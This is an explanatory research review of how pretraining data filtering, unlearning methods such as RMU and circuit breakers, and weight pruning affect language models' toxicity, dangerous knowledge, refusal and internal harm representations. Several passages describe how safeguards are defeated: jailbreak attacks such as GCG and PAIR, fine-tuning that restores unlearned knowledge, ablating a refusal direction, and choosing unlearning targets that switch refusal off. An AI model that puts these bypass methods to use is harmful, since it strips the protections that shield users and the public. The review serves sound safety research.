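For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The training data for every version included the same roughly 20 billion tokens of C4, which contains little toxic text. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content, at shares from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models on each mixture.

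Keeping the clean text constant fixes a weakness in the earlier filtering experiments, because no model loses ordinary text. The models with more 4chan data train on more text overall, but in a separate check with equal numbers of tokens, MMLU scores stayed between 31.2% and 32.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so all these models are weak.

Linear probes, trained on each attention head's output using statements from Toxigen, measured how well the models represented toxicity. Average probe accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the one with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The gain was small, but the number of highly accurate heads also grew, which matters because inference-time intervention steers only the most accurate heads.

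Training on clean data weakened the toxicity signal only slightly, and probes could still find it in the clean model's representations. But probe accuracy does not measure entanglement, which would require knowing the directions of Olmo's other features, and nobody has a full list of those. Extending the toy model's results to Olmo is therefore an argument by analogy, with some support from the probes.

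### How much easier does steering become?

Li and colleagues steered 30 attention heads in each model at three strengths. They had the models continue 3,000 prompts from Toxigen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to elicit toxic completions. An automated classifier, Perspective API, scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. They measured damage to each model's general use of language by its cross-entropy loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better. The table also includes results for a prompt that asks for respectful output and for two kinds of further training.

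| Intervention | Clean data: Toxigen | Clean data: Real Toxicity Prompts | Clean data: loss | 10% 4chan: Toxigen | 10% 4chan: Real Toxicity Prompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
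| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without intervention, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model on both tests. Weak steering made it the less toxic of the two, lowering its Toxigen score by 33 points, compared with 5 points for the clean model.

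However, steering at the same strength disrupted the 4chan model more than the clean one. Medium steering raised the loss by 0.12 in the clean model and 0.23 in the 4chan model, and strong steering raised it by 0.28 and 0.61. Steering shifts a head's outputs in proportion to how much they usually vary, and they may vary more in a model trained on a lot of toxic text. Strong steering also seriously degraded the 4chan model's predictions. Its loss rose to 3.23, a perplexity of about 25 compared with 14 before steering, so it was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens instead of 14.

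A fairer comparison matches the models by loss. The clean model has a loss of 2.88 with strong steering, and the 4chan model has a loss of 2.85 with medium steering. At these settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3).

The evidence that filtering makes a model harder to steer is stronger for light steering. With weak steering, the 4chan model scores 16.3 and 20.1 at a loss of 2.65. This is as good as or better than the clean model on all three measures, even though the clean model needs medium steering to get down to 28.3 and 20.4, at a loss of 2.72. The gains are larger on Toxigen, possibly because the researchers' head probes used text from the same collection.

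Toxic pretraining data also helps methods other than linear steering, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no steering direction. It trains a model on pairs of answers so that the preferred one becomes more likely. With 10% 4chan data in pretraining, the toxicity score after DPO was 27.5 instead of 38.9 on Toxigen and 13.0 instead of 29.7 on Real Toxicity Prompts, while the loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.73. Medium steering had a worse score on Real Toxicity Prompts and a much higher loss. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, the toxic data improved the score by less than three points on either test.

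On Toxigen, toxicity under steering was lowest with 10% 4chan data and rose again at higher shares, though it stayed below that of the clean model. The probe comparison used the 25% model, so a concept that was easier for a probe to read was not always easier to steer. Li and colleagues also picked the 10% model after seeing these Toxigen results, which probably makes its results look slightly better than they are. They advise developers to find the right share by experiment.

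Without steering, GCG, an automated search for text that makes a model comply with a harmful request, succeeded on 80% of requests with the clean model and 82% with the 4chan model. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%, respectively. The difference between the steered models is 15 requests out of 200, which could easily be chance, and the 4chan model's language was more damaged.

These results come from models with about a billion parameters, trained briefly on data that included one extreme source of toxic text, 4chan. 4chan posts have their own slang and format, so part of what became easier to steer may be the forum's style. It is unknown whether the milder toxicity scattered through ordinary web pages would help in the same way.

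The finding is also less useful for open models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the steering on, but anyone who downloads the weights can turn it off, leaving a model that scores 46.1 on Real Toxicity Prompts instead of 31.2.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used filtering for a different purpose, to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models that anyone can download. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter removed the 8.4% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. A less strict version used a classifier in the last phase of training to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged.

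The models answered multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, excluding those that other models could answer from the choices alone. The unfiltered model got 43.6% right and the lightly filtered one 33.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. On MMLU, they scored 45.7% and 44.7%, respectively.

The protection also lasted when O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with defences added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breakers, one of those added defences, but left the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology unchanged.

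Filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breakers prevented this, but none of the defences worked against fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. A filtered model with web search would therefore still need to recognise dangerous requests. The experiments don't show whether filtering affects that ability, because the models had no instruction tuning and so had not been trained to refuse.

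### Filtering out harmful text in general

Filtering has done worse when the aim was to make a model refuse. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. They then instruction-tuned each model on data that included examples of refusal, and fine-tuned it on maths problems. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after the maths fine-tuning. Each row from the third onwards adds to the row above it.

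| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus moderately harmful text, rewritten to explain the risks | 33.6% |
| Plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus educational text about why certain behaviour is wrong | 20.0% |
| Plus tags that mark harmful passages | about 8% |

Training only on the safest text made the model easier to exploit. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them. The narrower corpus could also have contributed. The full set of changes, which added data derived from the harmful text, did not cause this problem.

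Straight after instruction tuning, the models with standard and safety-focused pretraining both complied with almost no harmful requests. Their compliance rates diverged only after the maths training, so a developer who tested refusal just before release would have missed the weakness.

The tags work as a form of steering. During pretraining, the researchers inserted a special tag at random points in harmful passages. While the trained model writes, an algorithm called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. After the maths training, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time when the researchers had introduced the tags only during instruction tuning, and about 8% of the time when they had used them from pretraining.

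Maini and colleagues agree with Li and colleagues that removing harmful text can backfire. Li and colleagues leave toxic text unchanged and correct the model later, while Maini and colleagues rewrite or label the text so that the model learns what is wrong with it. Rewriting or labeling avoids releasing a base model that is more toxic than usual. In a test of models straight after pretraining, attacks succeeded 44% of the time against the standard model and 11% against the safety-trained one.

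### Knowledge and conduct

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these results. Knowledge of a laboratory technique is precise and comes from few documents, so a model trained without them can't easily reconstruct it. Being insulting or agreeing to a harmful request requires no rare facts. A model trained without text from 4chan still learns contemptuous words and the names of social groups, and a few examples in a prompt can show it how to combine them. On this account, filtering can withhold knowledge but can't reliably prevent bad conduct. It may even remove the examples from which the model would have learned to recognise such conduct.

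To test this, O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of Maini and colleagues' models, one of which had trained on filtered data. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, but it was substantially more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of compliance with harmful requests. These results fit the explanation, but O'Brien and colleagues call it speculation and warn that such small models may not represent larger ones.

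The two groups of studies also measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer dangerous questions, while Li and colleagues tested how easily a developer could suppress toxic output. Even with this distinction between knowledge and conduct, a model could lack the knowledge to answer a question about pathogens and also be worse at recognising the question as dangerous.

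Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, provide the most direct evidence on this point. They filtered medical text, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their method removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. At the largest model size, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the training compute to match the token-filtered model on medical text, compared with about 1/30 to match a document-filtered one.

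They then trained the models to refuse medical requests. The filtered models generalised from this training better than the unfiltered model did, which suggests that a model doesn't need to know a subject in order to refuse questions about it. This may be because noticing that a question is about medicine takes far less knowledge than answering it. But the models only had to recognise a topic, and medicine has a distinctive vocabulary. A harmful request can use the same words as a harmless one, so the result may not carry over to a general concept of harm.

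### Does the pattern hold with longer training?

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested the link between training data and internal representations in models with 1.7 billion parameters. These models are not much larger than Olmo-1B, but they trained on 600 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many. All of them started from the same data sources, but the researchers added the rewritten harmful text, refusals and tags at the start of training, after 20% or 60% of it, or never. Until these were added, each model trained only on safe text.

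Immediately after pretraining, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling, and the safest models were those whose interventions began after 20% or 60% of training. But the earlier the interventions began, the more cleanly linear probes on the final layer separated safe from harmful text, and steering with SafeBeam worked best when the interventions began at the start of training.

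As in Li and colleagues' results, early exposure to harmful subject matter made the concept more separable and steering more effective. This isn't a replication, because the models trained on rewritten harmful text instead of raw 4chan posts. SafeBeam also relies on the tags, so models that trained on more of them had an advantage that may have little to do with how well they had learned the concept of harm.

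Applying these findings to a commercial model is difficult because outsiders seldom know what its developer filtered. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones usually describe their harm filters in very general terms. The reports for ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, mention none. Filters also remove text that isn't toxic. In the survey's tests, one common list of banned words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. If a model resists steering, an outside researcher usually can't tell whether its training data contained too little toxic text or too little ordinary text about the people whom toxic text targets.

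## Does unlearning dangerous knowledge weaken refusal and harm detection?

Unlearning can weaken refusal, but doesn't always. One unlearned version of the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuses no harmful requests, while another lost about as much dangerous knowledge and still refuses as often as the original. The effect on harm detection is less certain, because the experiments below measure what unlearned models write, not whether probes still work on them. Unlike filtering, unlearning changes a finished model, so it can also break monitors and steering vectors that developers have built for it.

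### How RMU moves activations

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced both a test of dangerous scientific knowledge (WMDP) and a method for removing it, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). The method needs a forget set of text about the dangerous subject and a retain set of ordinary text. It fine-tunes the model to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = α × average of ‖h_new − c·u‖² over the forget set + average of ‖h_new − h_old‖² over the retain set

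Here h_new is a token's activation at a chosen layer of the model in training, and h_old is the same token's activation in a frozen copy of the original model. u is a random unit vector, c sets the length of the target c·u, and α sets the balance between forgetting and retaining. The forget term pulls activations on dangerous text towards the single point c·u, and the retain term keeps all other activations where they were.

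For example, let the target c·u be (6, 8). An activation of (2, 1) on dangerous text contributes 4² + 7² = 65 to the forget term. If training moves it to (5, 7), it contributes 2. If the same training moves an activation on ordinary text from (0, 1) to (0.1, 1), the retain term grows by 0.01.

The developer has to choose u once and keep it throughout training. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a close variant of RMU on Zephyr-7B, which originally answered 54.4% of WMDP questions correctly. With a fixed vector, the score fell to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With a new vector at every training step, the pushes in different directions cancelled out and the score stayed at 53.1%. The model's activations on dangerous text had a cosine similarity to the original activations of 0.11 with the fixed vector and 0.98 with the changing vector.

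*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* cites evidence that RMU can also fail when the original activation is longer than the random target. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes an adaptive version that avoids this by making the target's length proportional to the original activation's.

RMU replaces the whole activation, not just the part that carries dangerous knowledge. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises this as "feature-agnostic", since different kinds of knowledge can occupy overlapping parts of activation space. The same objection applies to safety signals. If an activation on a dangerous request also encodes that the request is harmful, the forget term removes that information too.

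### What a probe would read after RMU

Suppose training reaches its target exactly, so that every text on the dangerous subject has the activation c·u. A frozen harmfulness probe with weights w then gives all these texts the same score, c(w·u). Take c = 100 and a threshold of 1. If w·u is 0.005, the score is 0.5, and the probe would miss every dangerous request on the subject. If w·u is 0.02, the score is 2, and the probe would flag every text on the subject, including a student's legitimate questions.

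A refitted probe could easily learn to recognise the subject, because c·u lies far from the activations for ordinary text. But it couldn't separate a harmful request from a legitimate question about the same pathogen, because both would have the same activation. RMU could therefore cause drift for the subject and erasure for harmfulness within it at the same layer. Training only approaches its target, though, so some difference between the activations for the two requests would probably survive.

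The same problem affects the model's own refusal mechanism. A random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the direction for any given concept. Dang and colleagues prove a bound that puts its cosine similarity to a refusal direction in 4,096 dimensions between −0.06 and 0.06 with a probability of at least 99.8%. An activation at c·u would then have almost no component along the refusal direction, and the model might produce nonsense where it used to refuse. The bound assumes that all directions are equally likely, but the usual version of RMU draws only non-negative numbers for u, so the bound doesn't strictly cover it.

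However, the damage should not extend to layers before the altered ones. RMU changes weights in only a few neighbouring layers, fairly early in the model. Activations before those layers are unchanged, so a frozen probe that reads them gives the same scores as before.

RMU also needs the model to recognise dangerous text at or before the layer where the change happens, so that it moves activations on that text and leaves others alone. Barez and colleagues cite Arditi's analysis, which found that much of RMU's effect comes from noise that the model adds once it detects a hazardous context. Much unlearning hides knowledge instead of deleting it. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2025) recovered most of the dangerous capabilities of RMU models by fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples or by removing certain directions from the activations.

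These arguments make a complete loss of harm detection unlikely, but they are predictions that the experiments in the rest of this section don't test with probes. A direct test would compare frozen and refitted probes on harmful and legitimate requests about the same subject, at layers before and after the change.

### Circuit breakers and representation bending

Circuit breakers have no target vector. They only move harmful activations away from where they used to be. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, give the loss as:

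loss = α × max(0, cos(h_old, h_new)) on harmful answers + ‖h_new − h_old‖ on harmless text

The loss term for harmful data is zero once the angle between the old and new activations reaches 90°, so training doesn't push them further apart. The original paper, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), includes examples of refusal in its retain data. Leaving these out made the model more robust to attack but less capable.

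A new activation being at right angles to the old one doesn't determine a probe's score, unless the probe's weights point exactly along the old activation. Suppose the old activation is (2, 1), and the probe has weights (1, 0) and flags scores of 1 or more. Both (1, −2) and (−1, 2) are at right angles to (2, 1), but the probe scores them 1 and −1, so it flags only the first.

The loss acts on harmful answers, so the probes most at risk are those that check the model's text as it writes. Probes that check the user's request aren't direct targets, but changes to shared weights could still affect them.

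*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* found that activation vectors often become much longer once a circuit breaker takes effect, and that developers can detect this change, so a new monitor could use it as a signal. The paper also evaluated a harmfulness probe that stops the model when it detects harm, but as an alternative to circuit breakers, so it doesn't show how well the two work together.

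*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* uses the differences between old and new activations directly. Let v_safe be the change in a safe text's activation and v_unsafe the change in an unsafe text's activation. The loss is:

loss = ½‖v_safe‖ − α‖v_unsafe‖ − β × S + γ × KL

The first two terms keep safe activations close to the original and push unsafe ones as far away as possible. S is the average cosine similarity between activations on unsafe requests, so this term rewards the model for handling them all the same way, ideally by refusing. KL measures how much the model's predictions on safe text differ from the original model's.

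Both the safe and the unsafe texts include harmful requests, with safe answers in the safe texts and harmful answers in the unsafe ones. Since a request's activations can't depend on an answer that comes later, the first two terms push those activations in opposite directions. The method worked best from layer 20 onwards in the models tested, so probes and steering vectors at late layers are most at risk.

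| Method | Activations that change | Where they go | Safety tools most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Text on the dangerous subject | Towards one random vector | Probes, steering and refusal on that subject, from the altered layers onwards |
| Circuit breakers | Harmful answers | To at least 90° from the original | Probes that read the model's answer |
| Representation bending | Harmful requests with harmful answers | Far from the original, with unsafe requests close to each other | Late-layer probes and steering vectors |

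### How often do unlearned models refuse?

Six public versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each trained to unlearn dangerous biology with a different method, differ widely in how often they refuse harmful requests. The original model refuses 98% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and answers 73% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. A version made with ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU, answers only 34% of the questions correctly but still refuses 98% of the harmful requests. A version made with IDK-AP, which trains the model to say it doesn't know, answers 35% correctly and refuses none of the harmful requests.

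These two versions lost almost the same amount of measured knowledge, so the loss of knowledge can't by itself explain the loss of refusal. General damage to the model is a more likely contributor, since the IDK-AP version scores 47% on MMLU, compared with 65% for the ILU-RMU version.

In the ILU-RMU version, refusal also kept its original structure. Projecting out a refusal direction cut refusals from 98% to zero but restored none of the missing biology knowledge, which indicates that refusal and knowledge suppression use separate mechanisms in this version. The plain RMU version refused less than the original model, and projecting out a direction stopped only some of its refusals. A developer who steered with that direction would have less control over this model. The other three versions often wrote incoherent text, so their refusal rates mean little.

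All six versions come from one eight-billion-parameter model, and each method appears only once or twice. These versions show that unlearned models can differ greatly in how often they refuse, but not how much of the difference comes from the method rather than its settings.

*SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested two other models before and after RMU. The benchmark contains 3,000 harmful requests, 500 in each of six scientific subjects, and GPT-5 judges whether each answer violates a safety policy. RMU targeted biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Mixtral-8x7B, the violation rate fell from 79.2% to 57.2% in biology but barely changed in chemistry, from 67.0% to 65.8%. In Zephyr-7B, it fell from 93.0% to 87.0% in biology and rose from 75.0% to 77.8% in chemistry.

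If unlearning had broken refusal in general, violations should also have risen in the five subjects other than biology. On average, they rose there by 0.7 points in Mixtral and 0.4 points in Zephyr, which is well within the range of chance. But this is weak evidence about models with good safety training, because these two violated the policy on more than 80% of requests before unlearning and so had few refusals to lose.

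The benchmark also doesn't distinguish a refusal from a failed attempt. Mixtral's improvement in biology could mean that it refused more often or that it tried to help and wrote something useless. The second explanation fits RMU better because its loss doesn't reward refusing.

### Choosing the target can switch refusal on or off

RMU's random vector is only one possible target. Dang and colleagues replaced it with vectors for particular concepts, including refusal, to find out whether the choice affects how the model behaves afterwards. They obtained the refusal vector r from a probe that distinguishes harmful instructions from harmless ones, and used it in two ways:

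- **Addition:** the target for dangerous text is h_old + c·r, which moves the activation along the refusal vector.
- **Ablation:** the target is h_old − c(r·h_old)r, which removes the activation's component along r when c is 1.

The forget set contained text on dangerous biology and cybersecurity, and the retain set contained Wikipedia text. The researchers then counted typical refusal phrases in the models' answers to everyday and harmful instructions.

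| Model | Instructions | Training | Original | Random vector | Refusal vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Harmless | Addition | 3.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | Harmful | Ablation | 98.1% | 98.1% | 1.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | Harmless | Addition | 8.6% | 9.6% | 37.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | Harmful | Ablation | 90.3% | 82.7% | 49.0% |

Training on scientific text was enough to make Llama either refuse every harmless instruction or refuse almost no harmful ones. The retain set of Wikipedia articles didn't prevent this, probably because the articles contain neither requests nor refusals. A retain set protects activations only on text similar to its own, so a developer who wants to preserve refusal should include examples of refusals in the set.

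Adding the refusal vector and ablating it both also removed dangerous knowledge. Llama's WMDP score fell from 58.7% to 31.8% with addition and to 38.4% with ablation. Its MMLU score dropped by 8.7 points with ablation but only 1.3 points with addition. Tests of dangerous knowledge and general ability would therefore make unlearning by addition look successful, even though it made the model useless as an assistant.

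The table does not establish that a random vector is safe. Ablating one lowered Llama's WMDP score only to 57.5%, so the model had hardly unlearned anything, and its unchanged refusal rate of 98.1% is to be expected. Adding a random vector did unlearn, but the comparison for addition covers only harmless instructions. These comparisons omit the case closest to ordinary RMU, in which adding a random vector achieves unlearning and the model then receives harmful requests.

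Dang and colleagues obtained similar effects with truthfulness and sentiment. Adding or removing a truthfulness vector while the model ran, without any training, changed how truthful the answers were but didn't selectively remove dangerous knowledge. The training therefore does more than build a steering vector into the weights. They warn that someone could use the method to suppress safety behaviour, and recommend that developers document and review the forget set, retain set and target before release.

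### Unlearning refusal on one topic

Some developers want a model to refuse less in one area. A company that tests network security, for instance, may need help with requests that a general chatbot should decline. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) studied whether unlearning can reduce refusals in one area without affecting other topics. Their method removes refusals rather than knowledge, so it tests how closely refusals on different topics depend on each other.

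Researchers collected the refusals that Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B gave on one topic, then trained each model to make those refusals less likely. They did this for cybersecurity and for "safety", a broad category of harmful requests from public benchmarks, and then measured refusal on seven topics.

Unlearning cybersecurity refusals had fairly limited effects on refusals in other topics. Mistral's refusal rate fell from 67% to 6% on cybersecurity and from 94% to 64% on safety, but hardly changed on the other topics. Qwen's refusal rate fell from 93% to 10% on cybersecurity and only from 98% to 91% on safety.

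Unlearning safety refusals did much more damage. The last column of the table shows results for models that were also trained on a retain set of refusals from the other topics, along with some ordinary instructions.

| Model | Topic | Original refusal rate | After unlearning safety refusals | With retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Safety (the target) | 94.0% | 36.6% | 40.9% |
| Mistral | Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 10.0% | 69.5% |
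| Mistral | Bias | 96.5% | 39.5% | 56.5% |
| Mistral | Toxicity | 100% | 96.5% | 94.0% |
| Qwen | Safety (the target) | 98.0% | 18.3% | 16.1% |
| Qwen | Cybersecurity | 93.0% | 13.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen | Bias | 100% | 62.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen | Toxicity | 100% | 71.0% | 83.0% |

In both models, the refusal rate on cybersecurity ended up below the rate on the target topic. General ability barely changed, with Qwen's MMLU score falling from 71.7% to 71.5%.

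Mushtaq and colleagues say in their abstract that the retain set largely restores refusal, but in their discussion they call the results mixed. Their figures better support the second description. Mistral's refusal rate recovered completely on cybersecurity but regained only 17 of the 57 points it had lost on bias. Qwen regained about half of its loss on cybersecurity and a fifth on bias. The same retain set worked better when used with ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers, after which Mistral refused 96% of bias requests.

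To see whether the damage was predictable, the researchers examined the original Mistral model at layer 5, where earlier work suggests that the processing that determines refusal begins. For cybersecurity and for safety, they took activations from 200 prompts and computed the main direction along which these varied. They measured the cosine similarity between that direction and the activations for each of the other topics. The cybersecurity direction was most similar to safety prompts, while the safety direction was similar to prompts on all the other topics. This matches the damage, which was narrow after unlearning cybersecurity refusals and broad after unlearning safety refusals.

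Two interventions are too few to establish that overlap predicts damage, let alone causes it. Toxicity also fits the pattern poorly, because Mistral kept refusing nearly all toxic requests even though they overlapped with the safety direction. Still, the comparison takes little compute to run before unlearning, and it could help a developer decide which topics to include in the retain set.

"Emergent misalignment" in the paper's title usually refers to a model becoming broadly malicious after narrow training, for example on insecure code, but Mushtaq and colleagues measured only refusals. Their results show that refusals on different topics share a mechanism that training can damage, but not that removing facts about pathogens would damage it.

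### The ripple effect

Shared mechanisms can also make unlearning more beneficial, because removing some harmful answers can prevent others. Zhang and colleagues trained models to unlearn harmful answers to half of 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, then tested them on the other half. The models also improved on these unseen requests, which the researchers call a ripple effect. For example, a model that unlearns how to steal can also become unable to explain how to make a bomb.

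Unlearning made the jailbreaks much less successful. Before unlearning, ten handwritten jailbreak prompts made Mistral-7B answer 74% of the unseen requests, on average. This fell to 15% with RMU and 7% with circuit breakers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 68% to 0.5% with RMU and 4% with circuit breakers. Fine-tuning the models to refuse the same 100 training requests reduced the rates much less, to 27% for Mistral and 54% for Llama.

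Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models represent requests and answers. A jailbreak prompt moves a harmful request's activations far from their usual place, so a model trained to refuse the plain version may not detect the disguised one. The harmful answers stay close together whatever the prompt looks like, and they share steps, such as using a false ID, and stock openings, such as "Here's a plan". In one example, another unlearning method lowered the probability of the word "criminal" in an unseen answer from 0.51 to 0.00004.

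Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning*, also made a model safer by unlearning harmful answers. They first estimated how much each weight in Llama-2-7B-Chat's MLP layers contributed to useful answers, by multiplying the weight by the gradient of the loss. They then froze the most useful 80% and trained the rest to make harmful answers less likely. Freezing 80% made the model more than three times as resistant to an automated jailbreak as the other settings they tried. When they limited the training to layers 8 to 12, average accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by about 0.15%.

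Both studies are evidence against the idea that unlearning generally makes a model more dangerous. They don't show that refusal survives, because an attack also fails when the model writes nonsense. After RMU, Mistral's perplexity on harmful answers to unseen requests rose from 1.8 to about 4,600, so the model could barely produce such text. A developer could accept that outcome, but if the model fails to answer only because its activations are misdirected, it has no other safeguard once later fine-tuning undoes the misdirection.

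How often a model refuses harmless questions gives some indirect evidence of how well it detects harm. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, RMU raised Llama's rate of mistaken refusals from 4.0% to 11.6% but slightly lowered Mistral's, from 2.8% to 2.0%. A method that combined unlearning with explicit refusal training raised Llama's rate to 29.6%. So unlearning doesn't always make a model worse at telling harmless questions from harmful ones, and the refusal training that often accompanies unlearning may cause part of the increase in mistaken refusals.

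The ripple effect seems to contradict the SoSBench results, where unlearning biology had almost no effect on other subjects. The forget sets probably explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues used harmful answers, which share a style and purpose across topics. WMDP's forget sets consist of text about particular subjects, and a paper on viruses has little in common with instructions for synthesising a drug. Which safety signals unlearning affects may therefore depend more on the forget set than on whether the method is RMU or a circuit breaker.

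The effect was weaker for harms that don't depend on a specific procedure. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, still succeeded against the RMU version of Mistral on 52% of unseen requests. Many failures across methods involved open-ended tasks, such as writing a persuasive article that denies a genocide, because there are many ways to make up such claims. Requests with subtle bias, or whose harmfulness depends on the user's intent, also caused problems. The model still has to recognise the harm in requests like these and refuse them.

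### Interactions with other safeguards

Barez and colleagues' argument about blind spots concerns knowledge that a model needs to recognise danger. Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing this argument when they asked unlearned models 100 harmless questions related to the harmful material, such as how cash machines prevent fraud. Llama gave useful answers to 97% of the questions and Mistral to 99%. But explaining a security measure is easier than spotting an unfamiliar attack on it, and these models had unlearned harmful answers rather than the underlying science.

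Barez and colleagues also warn that a safeguard designed for one domain can create vulnerabilities in another, and that combining several safety techniques can compound the loss of performance. They present both as open problems and don't measure them. Mushtaq and colleagues' results partly support the first warning, since a change meant for one topic removed refusals on others.

The second warning matters most to a developer who unlearns one subject after another. Each round starts from a model that earlier rounds have degraded, so a method that does little harm once may do serious harm after five rounds. Barez and colleagues recommend working out which abilities depend on each other before removing any. Until there is a reliable way to do that, the developer has to measure refusal again after every round, on topics well outside the one just unlearned.

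## Can a model lose the ability to produce harm and still recognise it?

Models' written answers suggest that a model can lose the ability to produce harm and still recognise it. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues removed a tiny share of the weights from three chat models. The models became much worse at writing harmful answers, but the two that the researchers questioned further could still identify harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. A monitor needs the model only to recognise harm, so it might still work after the weights are removed. However, the researchers tested recognition by asking the models questions, not by reading their activations.

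### Choosing which weights to remove

The method scores each weight by how much it contributes to harmful answers. It starts from the loss L = −log p(answer | request), which is low when the model finds the answer likely. For a weight W, the score is:

score = W × ∂L/∂W

The gradient ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss rises as W increases. Setting W to zero changes the weight by −W, so it changes the loss by roughly −W × ∂L/∂W, which is minus the score. Suppose W is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2. The score is −0.1, so removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer about 10% less likely. Weights with negative scores therefore support the harmful answer, and weights with positive scores suppress it. The formula comes from a pruning method for saving compute, which ignores the sign. The sign matters here because removing weights with positive scores would make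 the model more harmful.

Orgad and colleagues averaged each weight's score over 412 harmful requests, paired with answers from a version of the same model that could no longer refuse. They also scored the weights on 412 ordinary instructions, ignoring the sign of the scores to protect any weight that strongly influenced useful answers. They then set to zero the weights that ranked near the top for harmful answers but not for ordinary ones.

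This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. In Llama-3.1-8B, the list for harmful answers started with the top 0.004% of weights, so most of those must also have mattered for ordinary answers, and only the rest were specific to harm.

The score is estimated for each weight separately and ignores how weights interact, so it can't predict exactly what happens when thousands are removed together. The evidence comes from testing the pruned models.

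### How much harmful ability did pruning remove?

A chat model that refuses everything would look harmless even if it could still write dangerous answers. The researchers therefore bypassed refusal in several ways before measuring harmfulness. An automated classifier scored the answers from 0 to 1, with high scores only for those that complied and gave specific, relevant information.

With one bypass, pruning lowered the average score from 0.55 to 0.04 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.17 to 0.00 in Qwen2.5-14B. The test requests came from the same collection as those used to choose which weights to prune. On a different collection, with two bypasses combined, Llama's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen2.5-32B still scored 0.46. Pruning weakened the ability to produce harm under the strongest attack but did not eliminate it.

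Two controls show that the choice of weights matters. Removing an equal number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect on harmfulness or general ability. Removing the next-ranked weights reduced harmfulness, but by less than removing the top-ranked ones.

The researchers also tried to remove factual knowledge by scoring weights on trivia questions. As trivia accuracy fell, the model's ability to write harmful answers fell roughly in proportion, so the method couldn't separate the two. This makes it less likely that the method can isolate whichever ability it targets.

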